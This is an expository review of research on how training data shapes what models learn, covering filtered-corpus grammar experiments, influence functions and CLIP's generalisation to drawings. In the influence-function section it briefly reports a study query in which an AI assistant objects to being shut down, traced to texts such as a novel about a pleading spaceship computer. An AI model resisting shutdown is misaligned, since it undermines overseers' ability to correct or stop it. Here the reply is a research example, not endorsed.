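Linguists have long debated the poverty of the stimulus argument, which claims that children hear too few examples of certain grammatical rules to learn them without some inborn knowledge of grammar. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested this claim by training language models on text similar to what children hear and read. They filtered corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words. They also trained on 100 million words, but left that corpus unfiltered because it represents more language than a young child would encounter.

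They tested four rules:

- **Questions.** "Will the man who did read the book leave?" brings forward the auxiliary of the main clause, whichever auxiliary comes first.
- **Islands.** A question word cannot refer to a gap inside certain clauses, so "What did the girl see whether he likes?" is wrong.
- **Binding.** In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the reflexive must refer to the girl.
- **"Wanna".** "When do you wanna laugh?" is fine, but "Who do you wanna laugh?" is not.

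The table gives accuracy (%) for models trained on 50 million words. Guessing would score 50%. The neural results are averages over three seeds. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four.

| Rule | Transformer, filtered corpus | Transformer, with direct evidence | 5-gram model, filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 53.8 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Islands | 72.2 | 76.2 | 61.4 |
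| Binding | 65.1 | 62.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | 84.9 | 75.2 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that transformers can learn all four rules without direct evidence is too strong for questions. The transformer's accuracy there is barely above guessing and below that of the 5-gram model, so local word patterns could account for all of it. They could also account for much of the success with "wanna". At 10 million words, the 5-gram model scored 77.4% on that rule and the transformer 77.7%.

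Binding provides the best evidence that the transformer learned more than short word sequences, since the 5-gram model scored below 50%. But the transformer's average score combines two very different results. It got 79.9% of pairs right when the wrong noun was in another clause, as in the example above, but 50.3% on pairs like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where it has to ignore "the girl".

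The comparison between the first two columns is less informative than it seems. Yang and colleagues could identify direct evidence only for questions and binding, in 0.22% and 0.067% of sentences respectively. Restoring it made little difference, perhaps because there was so little of it. The largest gap in the table is for "wanna", which the filter did not target. They suggest that removing other questions made those with "wanna" relatively more prominent. Chance may also play a part, because accuracy on this rule varied widely between seeds in some conditions.

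### Verbs that should not generalise

A learner that extends patterns to new cases also has to learn where they don't apply. English speakers say "Dad boiled some water" and "The water is boiling", but they say "The baby laughed" and not "Mom laughed the baby". Children make such mistakes and later stop, mostly without being corrected. According to one theory, preemption, hearing "Mom made the baby laugh" teaches them that this is how to express the idea, which is evidence against "Mom laughed the baby". According to a rival theory, entrenchment, hearing "laugh" in any sentence is evidence against the uses of it they never hear.

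Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested preemption by fine-tuning, not by pretraining on an edited corpus. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a model of 124 million parameters, on 5,000 sentences per condition. The sentences used verbs such as "donate", where the conventional form is "donated the books to the library" and the unconventional one is "donated the library the books". They measured the gap

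ΔS = S(unconventional) − S(conventional)

where S is surprisal, the average negative log-probability per word in bits. A larger gap means a stronger preference for the conventional form. Over five seeds, tripling the conventional form changed the gap by +0.73, and tripling the unconventional form changed it by −0.29. Giving the two forms equal frequency changed it by −0.43, and verbs with balanced data hardly changed.

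Guo and colleagues argue that the difference between 0.73 and 0.29 supports preemption, since sensitivity to frequency alone should produce changes of equal size. They acknowledge that the difference could also arise because GPT-2's original corpus already favoured the conventional forms, and reinforcing that preference may be easier than reversing it. Another problem is that the gap in surprisal can grow even when the model assigns the unconventional form the same probability as before. For example, if training lowers the surprisal of the conventional form from 5 to 4.3 bits and leaves the unconventional form at 6, the gap grows by 0.7 bits.

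Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) make this criticism in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* and avoid the problem by measuring only the unconventional form. They also trained their models from scratch, on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For each of six verbs, they removed either every sentence like "She made me laugh" or the same number of other sentences with that verb. If preemption explained why models avoid sentences like "Tommy laughed Mary", the first edit should have made those sentences more probable than the second did. For most of the verbs, the first edit made them less probable.

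The likely reason is that verbs such as "boil" appear in both patterns, as in "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". A model can learn from these verbs that the two patterns go together, and then treat "made me laugh" as evidence for "laughed me". When Wang and colleagues removed all 7,452 sentences with the "made me laugh" pattern, whatever the verb, the wrong forms became slightly more probable, as preemption predicts.

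The edits for single verbs were very small, only 15 sentences for "smile" and 99 for "laugh". The effect also changed sign for two of the six verbs when the researchers kept word endings such as "-ed", which they had stripped from the main corpus. The direction of the effect for any one verb is therefore uncertain. But if the explanation is right, the process that helps a model accept "a beautiful five days" without examples can also make "Tommy laughed Mary" more probable.

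## Tracing an output back to individual training documents

Dai and colleagues used influence functions to search for indirect evidence about grammar, but the method works for any text that a trained model outputs. It scores each training document by its estimated contribution to that text. The highest-scoring documents might state the answer, show how to work it out, or be more loosely connected to it. Gaps in the corpus matter a great deal if models mostly need documents that state the answer, and less if they can use the other kinds.

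### The leave-one-out question

Suppose training had left out one document, z. How much worse would the model predict some other text, z'? A direct answer would take one retraining for every document in the corpus. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s to estimate it from a single fitted model, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. The formula is

I(z, z') = ∇L(z')ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

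L is the model's loss on a text. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that show how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. ∇L(z') is the same list for the other text, the query. H is the Hessian, a square table of numbers that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) derive the formula from the leave-one-out question. A fully trained model sits at the minimum of the average loss, where the gradients of its n training documents sum to zero. Removing z upsets this balance, and the parameters shift by about (1/n) · H⁻¹∇L(z) to a new minimum. The inverse Hessian converts the gradient into a parameter shift, which is small where the loss curves sharply, because the other documents' gradients soon counter it, but can be large where the loss is almost flat. Multiplying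 the shift by ∇L(z') gives the change in loss on the query. The formula omits 1/n because it is the same for every document. A positive score means that removing z would raise the loss on z', so z supported the output.

An invented model has two parameters and 1,000 training documents. Its Hessian is diagonal, with entries 4 and 0.5, so the inverse has diagonal entries 0.25 and 2. The query's gradient is (2, 1).

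| Document | Gradient | Influence | Without the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.5) | 2 × 0.25 × 3 + 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 0.5 = 6.5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2 × 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.5 | 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 |

Removing B would raise the loss on the query by about 4.5/1,000, or 0.0045, and removing A would raise it by 0.0025. B matters more because it mainly affects the second parameter, which the other documents constrain only weakly. Comparing gradients without accounting for curvature would rank A first.

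### Three ways to approximate the curvature

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, the matrix has about 15 quadrillion entries and is far too large to store, let alone invert. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three ways around this problem.

| Method | What replaces the Hessian | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, so every direction counts equally | None |
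| TrackStar | A measure of which directions gradients usually point in | One pass over the training data |
| K-FAC | An estimate of the curvature within each layer | One pass over the training data |

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces TrackStar, which uses gradient similarity, the last column of the invented example. TrackStar shrinks the directions that many gradients share, such as those that come from the wording of a question template and have little to do with the particular fact. It also compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves the comparisons between gradients. The compressed gradients for 365 million passages still took up 87 terabytes.

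K-FAC stays closest to the original formula. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces them with two tables of a million entries each, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. This assumes that layers can be treated separately and that the inputs are statistically independent of those gradients, neither of which is strictly true. A refinement called EK-FAC corrects some of the error with another pass over the data.

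Researchers often also divide each gradient by its length. Otherwise, a few documents with very large gradients tend to rank highest for every query.

### Facts and procedures

Before 2023, the largest model anyone had applied influence functions to was an image model with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) used EK-FAC to apply them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training texts merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply, and one was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

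Larger models therefore seemed to draw on text related in meaning. Influence was also spread over many texts, which is evidence against typical outputs being copied from a handful of memorised passages. However, a text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. By that rule, "Paris is the capital of France" would have little influence on how a model completes "The capital of France is". Co-occurrence counts ignore word order, so they may overstate how many documents are useful for a given question.

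Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models reason by retrieving answers they have seen. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

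For the smaller model, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, which was given more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30% and zero. The absence of answers from the sample does not fully explain the low figures for mathematics, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to individual steps in documents ranked below the top 500.

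The documents that ranked highly often described the method. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, although the questions used different numbers. There was no such correlation for most factual questions.

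Ruis and colleagues infer that developers may not need to cover every case in pretraining if the corpus demonstrates procedures well. Their evidence supports this for familiar kinds of problems with new numbers, which is the mildest form of novelty. They also selected tasks the models already solved at least 80% of the time, so the study provides little evidence about where procedures fail. Razeghi and colleagues had found that earlier models multiplied common numbers far more accurately than rare ones, a gap that a fully general procedure would not produce.

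Another weakness is that the sample covers only a small part of the pretraining data, so it could exclude the few documents that matter most for mathematics. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the top documents were clearly relevant and because control questions that only looked like the mathematical ones mostly lacked the correlation. They also checked by retraining that removing influential documents lowers accuracy more than removing random ones, but they did this only for fine-tuning data.

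The contrast between facts and procedures is also less clear than it looks. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search the whole 160-billion-token corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of 5,415 facts. At least one of TrackStar's ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact for 51.5% of the facts, compared with 84.5% for BM25, the word-matching method that Nadkarni and colleagues used to find documents to edit.

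Training the model for one more step on a passage retrieved by TrackStar raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage retrieved by BM25. Some of the influential passages seem to help the model guess well. For the statement that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu, and the model may have learned to link such names with Ethiopia. Other passages seem irrelevant, such as the podcast advertisement that ranked top for Cadillac's origins in Detroit.

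This measure favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small training step depends mainly on how closely two gradients align, which is close to what TrackStar computes. Also, if the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, training the finished model on that passage again may change it little. The result is therefore better evidence of which passages would change the model now than of which passages it originally learned from.

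### Topics behind social and scientific reasoning

Influence scores for single documents are noisy, so *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averages them over groups of documents. The study sorted 5.68 million documents from the pretraining data of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 groups, such as "Social Life" in the format "Q&A Forum". It then used TrackStar to score each group's influence on four tests, one each for social reasoning, social knowledge, scientific reasoning and scientific knowledge.

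Across the 576 groups, influence scores for SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those for the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature had a positive influence on SocialIQA and a negative one on the other three, where technical documentation had its strongest positive influence. The highest-scoring group for SocialIQA combined "Literature" with "Customer Support".

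To check that these regions matter, the researchers fine-tuned the model to forget the most influential documents in a topic, and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents in the same topic. They did this for all 24 topics with three seeds each. The published version of the study, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median extra loss of accuracy:

| Test | Extra loss from forgetting influential documents (points) |
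|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social reasoning) | 1.60 |
| MMLU STEM (scientific knowledge) | 0.20 |
| MMLU Social Sciences (social knowledge) | 0.17 |
| ARC-Challenge (scientific reasoning) | −0.26 |

The experiment clearly supports only the result for social reasoning. For scientific reasoning, forgetting the supposedly influential documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. Unlearning also differs from leaving documents out of training, because it pushes a finished model away from a text and may damage related abilities in the process. Ai2, which develops Olmo, warns against using the results as a recipe, for example by adding literature to improve social reasoning.

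### A test with a known answer

None of these studies had a known set of pretraining documents that the method ought to find. To get one, Sindlinger and colleagues used filtered-corpus training. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the full model gets a test item right, it presumably learned to do so from the removed sentences, and a good attribution method should rank them highly.

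They did this for four constructions with GPT-2-type models, trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the full model, then the filtered one, on pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. Guessing would score 50%.

| Construction | Example pair | 68 million | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
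| Negative polarity | I'm not playing / I'm playing anymore | 34.0 → 18.0 | 41.0 → 26.0 | 73.0 → 46.0 | 86.0 → 54.0 |
| "There" with quantifiers | There are few / all cars | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran / Which ran girls? | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

With 5.6 billion tokens, filtering reduced accuracy on three of the four constructions to near or below chance. The exception was "there", perhaps because the filter missed some examples or because the construction is easy to learn from other text. The size of the drop can depend on the scoring method. For negative polarity, scoring by total sentence probability penalises the correct version because it has an extra word. When the researchers adjusted for length, accuracy in the largest model fell only from 99% to 91%.

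For facts, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about pairs such as Warsaw and Poland, and counted a fact as learned only if the model answered correctly in three different wordings. For each learned fact, they removed the sentences that named both halves, and those that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% on 601 facts in the openly licensed text, and from 20.5% to 17.3% on 3,221 facts in Wikipedia, a second model's corpus.

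Individual facts changed more than these averages show. The first full model recalled about 113 facts, and the filtered one lost 52 of them but gained about 30 others. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing a name such as Warsaw also removes a wrong answer that the model might otherwise give to other questions. Chance may also account for some of the changes, since the two models were trained on their data in different orders and each was trained only once. More than half of the recalled facts survived, as many did when Nadkarni and colleagues edited documents.

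The retrieval test used only the items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each item, the researchers ranked sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect version, then counted how many of the top ten had the property.

| Property | Best influence method | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with quantifiers | K-FAC | Up to 86% | Lower |
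| Wh-islands | K-FAC | Up to 51% | About the same |
| Negative polarity | K-FAC | Up to 51% | Lower |
| Reflexives | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, openly licensed text | TrackStar | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | 26% | Lower |

Gradient similarity did worst, so the correction for curvature is worth the extra computation. BM25's perfect score on reflexives is less impressive than it looks, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so BM25 only has to match that word. Its poor score on facts is partly an artefact, because subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" cancels out "Paris" and leaves BM25 searching for "France" alone. It did much better when it ranked sentences using only the correct statement.

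Outside such an experiment, nobody has a matching wrong sentence to subtract. Ranking training documents by the correct sentence alone worked about as well as subtracting for facts, wh-islands and "there", but not for reflexives or negative polarity items.

### Influential text without the target property

Most of the sentences K-FAC retrieved for a fact did not state it. With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one half of the fact and 19% named both. For the constructions, many of the retrieved sentences that lacked the property were still related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model prefer "himself" in "The boy hurt himself".

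Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the retrieved sentences, so their test cannot show whether these near misses are errors or real causes. Dai and colleagues did retrain, and for the five constructions where they could make the comparison, removing 60,000 influential sentences without the construction lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences that contained it. Removing the sentences selected for a construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with only 0.3 points for removing sentences selected for a different construction.

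A 30% score for reflexives may therefore reflect how models learn them as well as how badly the method searches. But how models learn does not explain all of the method's poor results. Among the top sentences for facts, 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to dividing by the length of the gradient. In a very short text, a single name makes up most of the gradient.

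### Unfinished training, random seeds and groups

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss. Developers of large models stop training well before that, and the loss can be flat or curve downwards in some directions. If the second parameter in the invented example had a curvature of 0, the inverse would not exist. If its curvature were −0.5, B's score would change from 4.5 to −3.5.

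The usual remedy replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative eigenvalues and adds a constant, called damping, to its diagonal. The choice of constant can change the ranking. In the invented example, damping of 2 reverses the order, with A scoring 1.20 and B 1.13.

As Grosse and colleagues explain, the result now estimates how the finished model would respond to a little more weight on the document while staying close to its current parameters and outputs, rather than what would have happened if training had left the document out. Such an estimate would probably miss a document that helped reorganise the whole model early in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend the method by showing that influence functions also arise as a limit of tracing an example's effect through the steps of training. This derivation does not require the loss to have a single lowest point.

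Scores also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports that several common methods, including some related to gradient similarity and TrackStar, gave inconsistent scores when only the order of the training data changed. Unlike Dai and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed, so some of the differences they found between methods may not hold with another.

Even exact scores for individual documents can't reliably be added up to predict the effect of removing several. If two documents state the same fact and either is enough to teach it, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero, but if both are removed, the model doesn't learn the fact. The sum can also be too high. If a model needs both documents to answer a question, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 10% if either is missing, each document scores 80 points. Adding the scores predicts a loss of 160 points, but removing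 both lowers accuracy by only 80.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for each pair of training examples to capture how their effects overlap or reinforce each other. On six combinations of dataset and small model, this method predicted the result of retraining without a group of examples much better than adding up individual influence scores did. It also helped choose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model, where ordinary influence scores had done worse than random selection. Nobody has yet shown that it works across a whole pretraining corpus, where the number of pairs is enormous.

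Redundancy may be one reason influence functions are so poor at tracing facts. Every fact in Sindlinger and colleagues' test had at least ten sentences naming both halves of it, so removing any one of them may barely affect the model. Averaging over topics, as Matlin and colleagues do, does not solve this, since a topic full of interchangeable documents could have a low average influence and still be indispensable as a whole.

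## Removing a visual domain from image and text data

Influence scores can miss a group of interchangeable training examples. Removing the whole group and retraining avoids this problem if researchers can find its members. Images suit this design because people can usually tell a photograph from a drawing. Researchers can test whether a model trained on photographs of lions, but on no drawings of anything, recognises a drawing of a lion. This tests generalisation to a new domain, whereas the grammar experiments tested new arrangements of familiar words.

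Most of this research uses CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on 400 million images with captions from the web. CLIP was much better than earlier models at recognising objects in sketches, paintings and unusual photographs. Researchers have since tried to find out whether it learned to generalise to such images or did well because its training data included many of them.

### How CLIP classifies images

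CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. At each training step, CLIP receives a batch of N image–caption pairs and has to match them up. The loss for the images is

L = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ]

Here s_ij is the cosine similarity between image i and caption j, which is 1 if their lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The constant τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption out of the N in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption, with the images as the options. This is a contrastive loss, meaning that minimising it makes matching pairs more similar and other pairs less similar.

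To classify an image, CLIP compares it with a caption for each possible class, such as "a photo of a lion" or "a photo of a barn", and picks the most similar caption. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, even though the training data may include photos and drawings of lions.

### Effective robustness

ImageNet is the standard test, and several other test sets cover some or all of its 1,000 classes with different kinds of image. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. ObjectNet has photographs of objects taken from odd angles and against random backgrounds.

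A model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on these tests too, so a high score on sketches may only mean that the model is good at classifying images in general. Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers plot the two accuracies for many models trained on ImageNet and fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the shifted test from accuracy on the standard one. The effective robustness of a new model f is

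ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_standard(f))

Suppose ImageNet models that score 70% on the standard test typically score 20% on sketches. A new model that scores 70% on the standard test and 45% on sketches has an effective robustness of 25 points. Another model scores 80% on the standard test and 30% on sketches. If 30% is the sketch score expected of ImageNet models at 80%, its effective robustness is zero, although it does better on sketches than the typical 70% model.

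### Language or data?

CLIP differed from earlier image models in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its effective robustness: the size of the training set, the kinds of images in it, the use of captions in training, the captions used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

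They ruled out dataset size because in earlier work, training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. To test the role of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained a CLIP model on the photographs with this text, and an ordinary classifier on the same photographs with class labels. The two models had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP.

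That comparison is weaker for sketches than for photographs. The best of these CLIP models trained on the Flickr text scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. A benefit from captions would be hard to see in sketch scores so close to zero.

A second experiment took the opposite approach and removed the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP models trained on this dataset were known to be robust. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The resulting classifier's accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's, although its training used hardly any language.

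Effective robustness barely changed when Fang and colleagues varied the captions at test time or trained on ImageNet with a contrastive loss. They concluded that the training distribution was its main cause. But YFCC-15M and ImageNet differ in subject, style, variety and much else, so the experiments don't show which property of the data matters. Training on a varied web corpus might give a model features that work on any image, or the corpus might already contain thousands of sketches.

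### Removing images similar to the tests

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested a narrow version of the second explanation. They first removed duplicates and near duplicates from LAION-400M, a public web corpus, leaving about 200 million images (LAION-200M). About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while only 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on the sketches with the least similar matches in its corpus and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

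To find out how much these matches mattered, the researchers made LAION-200M as unlike the sketches as ImageNet is. They measured similarity s with an existing CLIP model. For each test image t, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image x that was more similar still:

remove x if s(t, x) > max_y s(t, y), where y ranges over ImageNet's training images

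They added ImageNet's training images to the corpus so that both datasets would have the same closest match for each sketch, then trained a new CLIP model. Removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%, a relative loss of 10.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%, a reported relative loss of 4.8%.

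An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on photographs would be expected to get about 14% on the sketches. The pruned CLIP model therefore still had an effective robustness of about 30 points. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's performance, and that CLIP probably learns more general features because its data is large and diverse.

However, their rule removes only images that are very similar to a test image in both content and style. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the rule removes sketches that look like it but may keep sketches of cats, chairs and other dogs. The researchers acknowledged that they were not measuring performance on an unseen domain. That would require a classifier that could find every sketch, and they doubted that anyone could draw a clear boundary between sketches and other images. It is unclear, for example,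 whether a photograph of a tattooed arm counts as a sketch.

### Separating photographs from renditions

A year later, some of the same researchers built such a classifier. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways a test can overlap with training data. In sample contamination, the training data contains copies or near copies of the test images. In domain contamination, it contains images from the test's domain, such as drawings, even if none resembles a particular test image.

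One researcher labelled 19,000 random images from LAION-200M as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, even with a watermark or a fake background. Images with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches, paintings and cartoons, counted as renditions. Images of tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back counted as ambiguous. Two other researchers relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them.

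The team trained several classifiers, all built on an existing CLIP model, using 13,000 of the labelled images. They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions. They set both strictly enough that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct. As a result, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions in that set.

Applied to LAION-200M, they yielded two new corpora:

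- **LAION-Natural**, with 57 million photographs and other realistic images
- **LAION-Rendition**, with 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images

The remaining 64% of LAION-200M went into neither.

The classifiers also showed that the 2023 study had left most of the renditions in place. In the corpus pruned for all six of the study's tests, at least 6.4% of the images were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning. About 12 million of the original 16 million remained, so the model that seemed to generalise to sketches had trained on millions of drawings.

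Many of the test sets also mixed domains. DomainNet contains images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, including painting. Of 1,000 images that the researchers labelled from its painting test set, 101 were natural and 104 were ambiguous. The researchers used the same classifiers to make versions of the test sets that each contained images from only one domain.

### Training without renditions

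The central experiment compares four CLIP models, each trained from scratch on 57 million images. The first was trained on LAION-Natural. The second and third were trained on the same data, but with 13 million and 16 million of the natural images, respectively, replaced by renditions. The fourth was trained on a random part of LAION-200M. The table gives accuracy (%) on the clean tests, averaged over five tests of natural images and seven of renditions.

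| Training corpus | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 16 million renditions swapped in | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| Random web images | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. All four corpora are the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the difference.

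The model trained only on natural images scored 21.98% on the original rendition tests, about 4 points higher than on the clean ones, while the model trained with 13 million renditions scored almost the same on both. The photographs mixed into the original tests had made transfer from natural images to renditions look better than it was.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between natural and random web images with smaller corpora of 16, 30 and 45 million images. At every size, the model trained on natural images was about 40% as accurate as the model trained on random images on most rendition tests. This consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation and suggests that adding more natural images would not close the gap, at least within this range.

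LAION-Natural lacks both renditions and the ambiguous images that make up a large part of the web, so comparing it with random web images does not isolate the effect of renditions. The random corpus contained an estimated 4.5 to 8 million renditions, yet the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the model trained with 13 million. Ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, may have helped, or the first few million renditions may have provided most of the benefit. The swaps are better evidence about the effect of renditions because they use only images from the two clean corpora.

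The classifier's mistakes could also have affected the result. If 2% of LAION-Natural was misclassified, it contained over a million images that were not plainly natural, and some of them would have been renditions. Without any renditions, accuracy might have been lower than 17.81%.

Differences in what the images depict could exaggerate the gap. The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each corpus, and people draw some things more often than they photograph them. Swapping in renditions may therefore have added examples of objects that were rare in LAION-Natural, which would raise accuracy because the model saw those objects more often, as well as because it saw more styles. Accuracy on natural images barely changed, which limits the likely size of this effect but does not rule it out.

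### Mixing the two domains

The team also varied the proportions while keeping the total number of images fixed. When natural images and renditions were given equal importance, the best results came from corpora in which renditions made up a quarter to a half of the images. This is well above their share of LAION-200M, which the researchers estimate at between 7.9% and 13.9%. A developer who cared mainly about photographs would want fewer renditions. The best range was similar for all the corpus sizes tested, although the supply of 16 million renditions limited how large the corpora could be.

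In another experiment, the researchers kept the number of natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Photographs of lions, for example, evidently help a model recognise drawings of lions, though each drawing helps more. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, but the benefit soon levelled off.

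### Sketches of objects never seen as sketches

A web corpus without renditions lacks sketches, cartoons and paintings. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) instead removed one style at a time and controlled which objects appeared in that style, so they could compare a new domain (no sketches at all) with a new combination (sketches of cats and photographs of lions, but no sketches of lions).

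They started with the captioned ImageNet photographs from Fang and colleagues and added photographs of all 345 DomainNet objects. They then added different selections of DomainNet's clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" images (very rough doodles), keeping the total number of images roughly the same. The test always used sketches of the same 15 objects, including a lion, a banana and a saxophone. The model had to choose among all 345 objects, so random guessing would score 0.3%.

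| Sketches in training | Other styles in training | Accuracy on sketches of the 15 objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 19.5 |
| None | Yes | 30.1 |
| The 330 other DomainNet objects | No | 19.2 |
| The 330 other DomainNet objects | Yes | 28.1 |
| Objects that are not answer options | No | 27.1 |
| Objects that are not answer options | Yes | 36.9 |
| All 345 DomainNet objects | No | 50.3 |
| All 345 DomainNet objects | Yes | 44.3 |

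Adding other styles raised accuracy from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the model had not trained on any DomainNet sketches. Clip art and paintings helped the most, while infographics and doodles had little effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Variety therefore seems to help when the added styles have something in common with the new one.

Surprisingly, adding sketches of 330 other objects did not help further. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of those 330 objects, the model can learn that sketches always do. It is then less likely to label a sketch of a lion "lion", because it has seen lions only in other styles, and may instead choose an animal it has seen as a sketch.

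They tested this with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch of objects that were not among the 345 answer options. The model could still learn what sketches look like, but the shortcut no longer favoured any of the wrong answers. Accuracy rose to 36.9%. The replacement sketches also came from a different collection with different objects, which might itself have raised accuracy. The researchers therefore ran another experiment in which they kept these sketches in the corpus and varied how many of the 330 competing objects also appeared as sketches. Accuracy generally rose as they removed sketches of the competing objects, which is consistent with the shortcut explanation.

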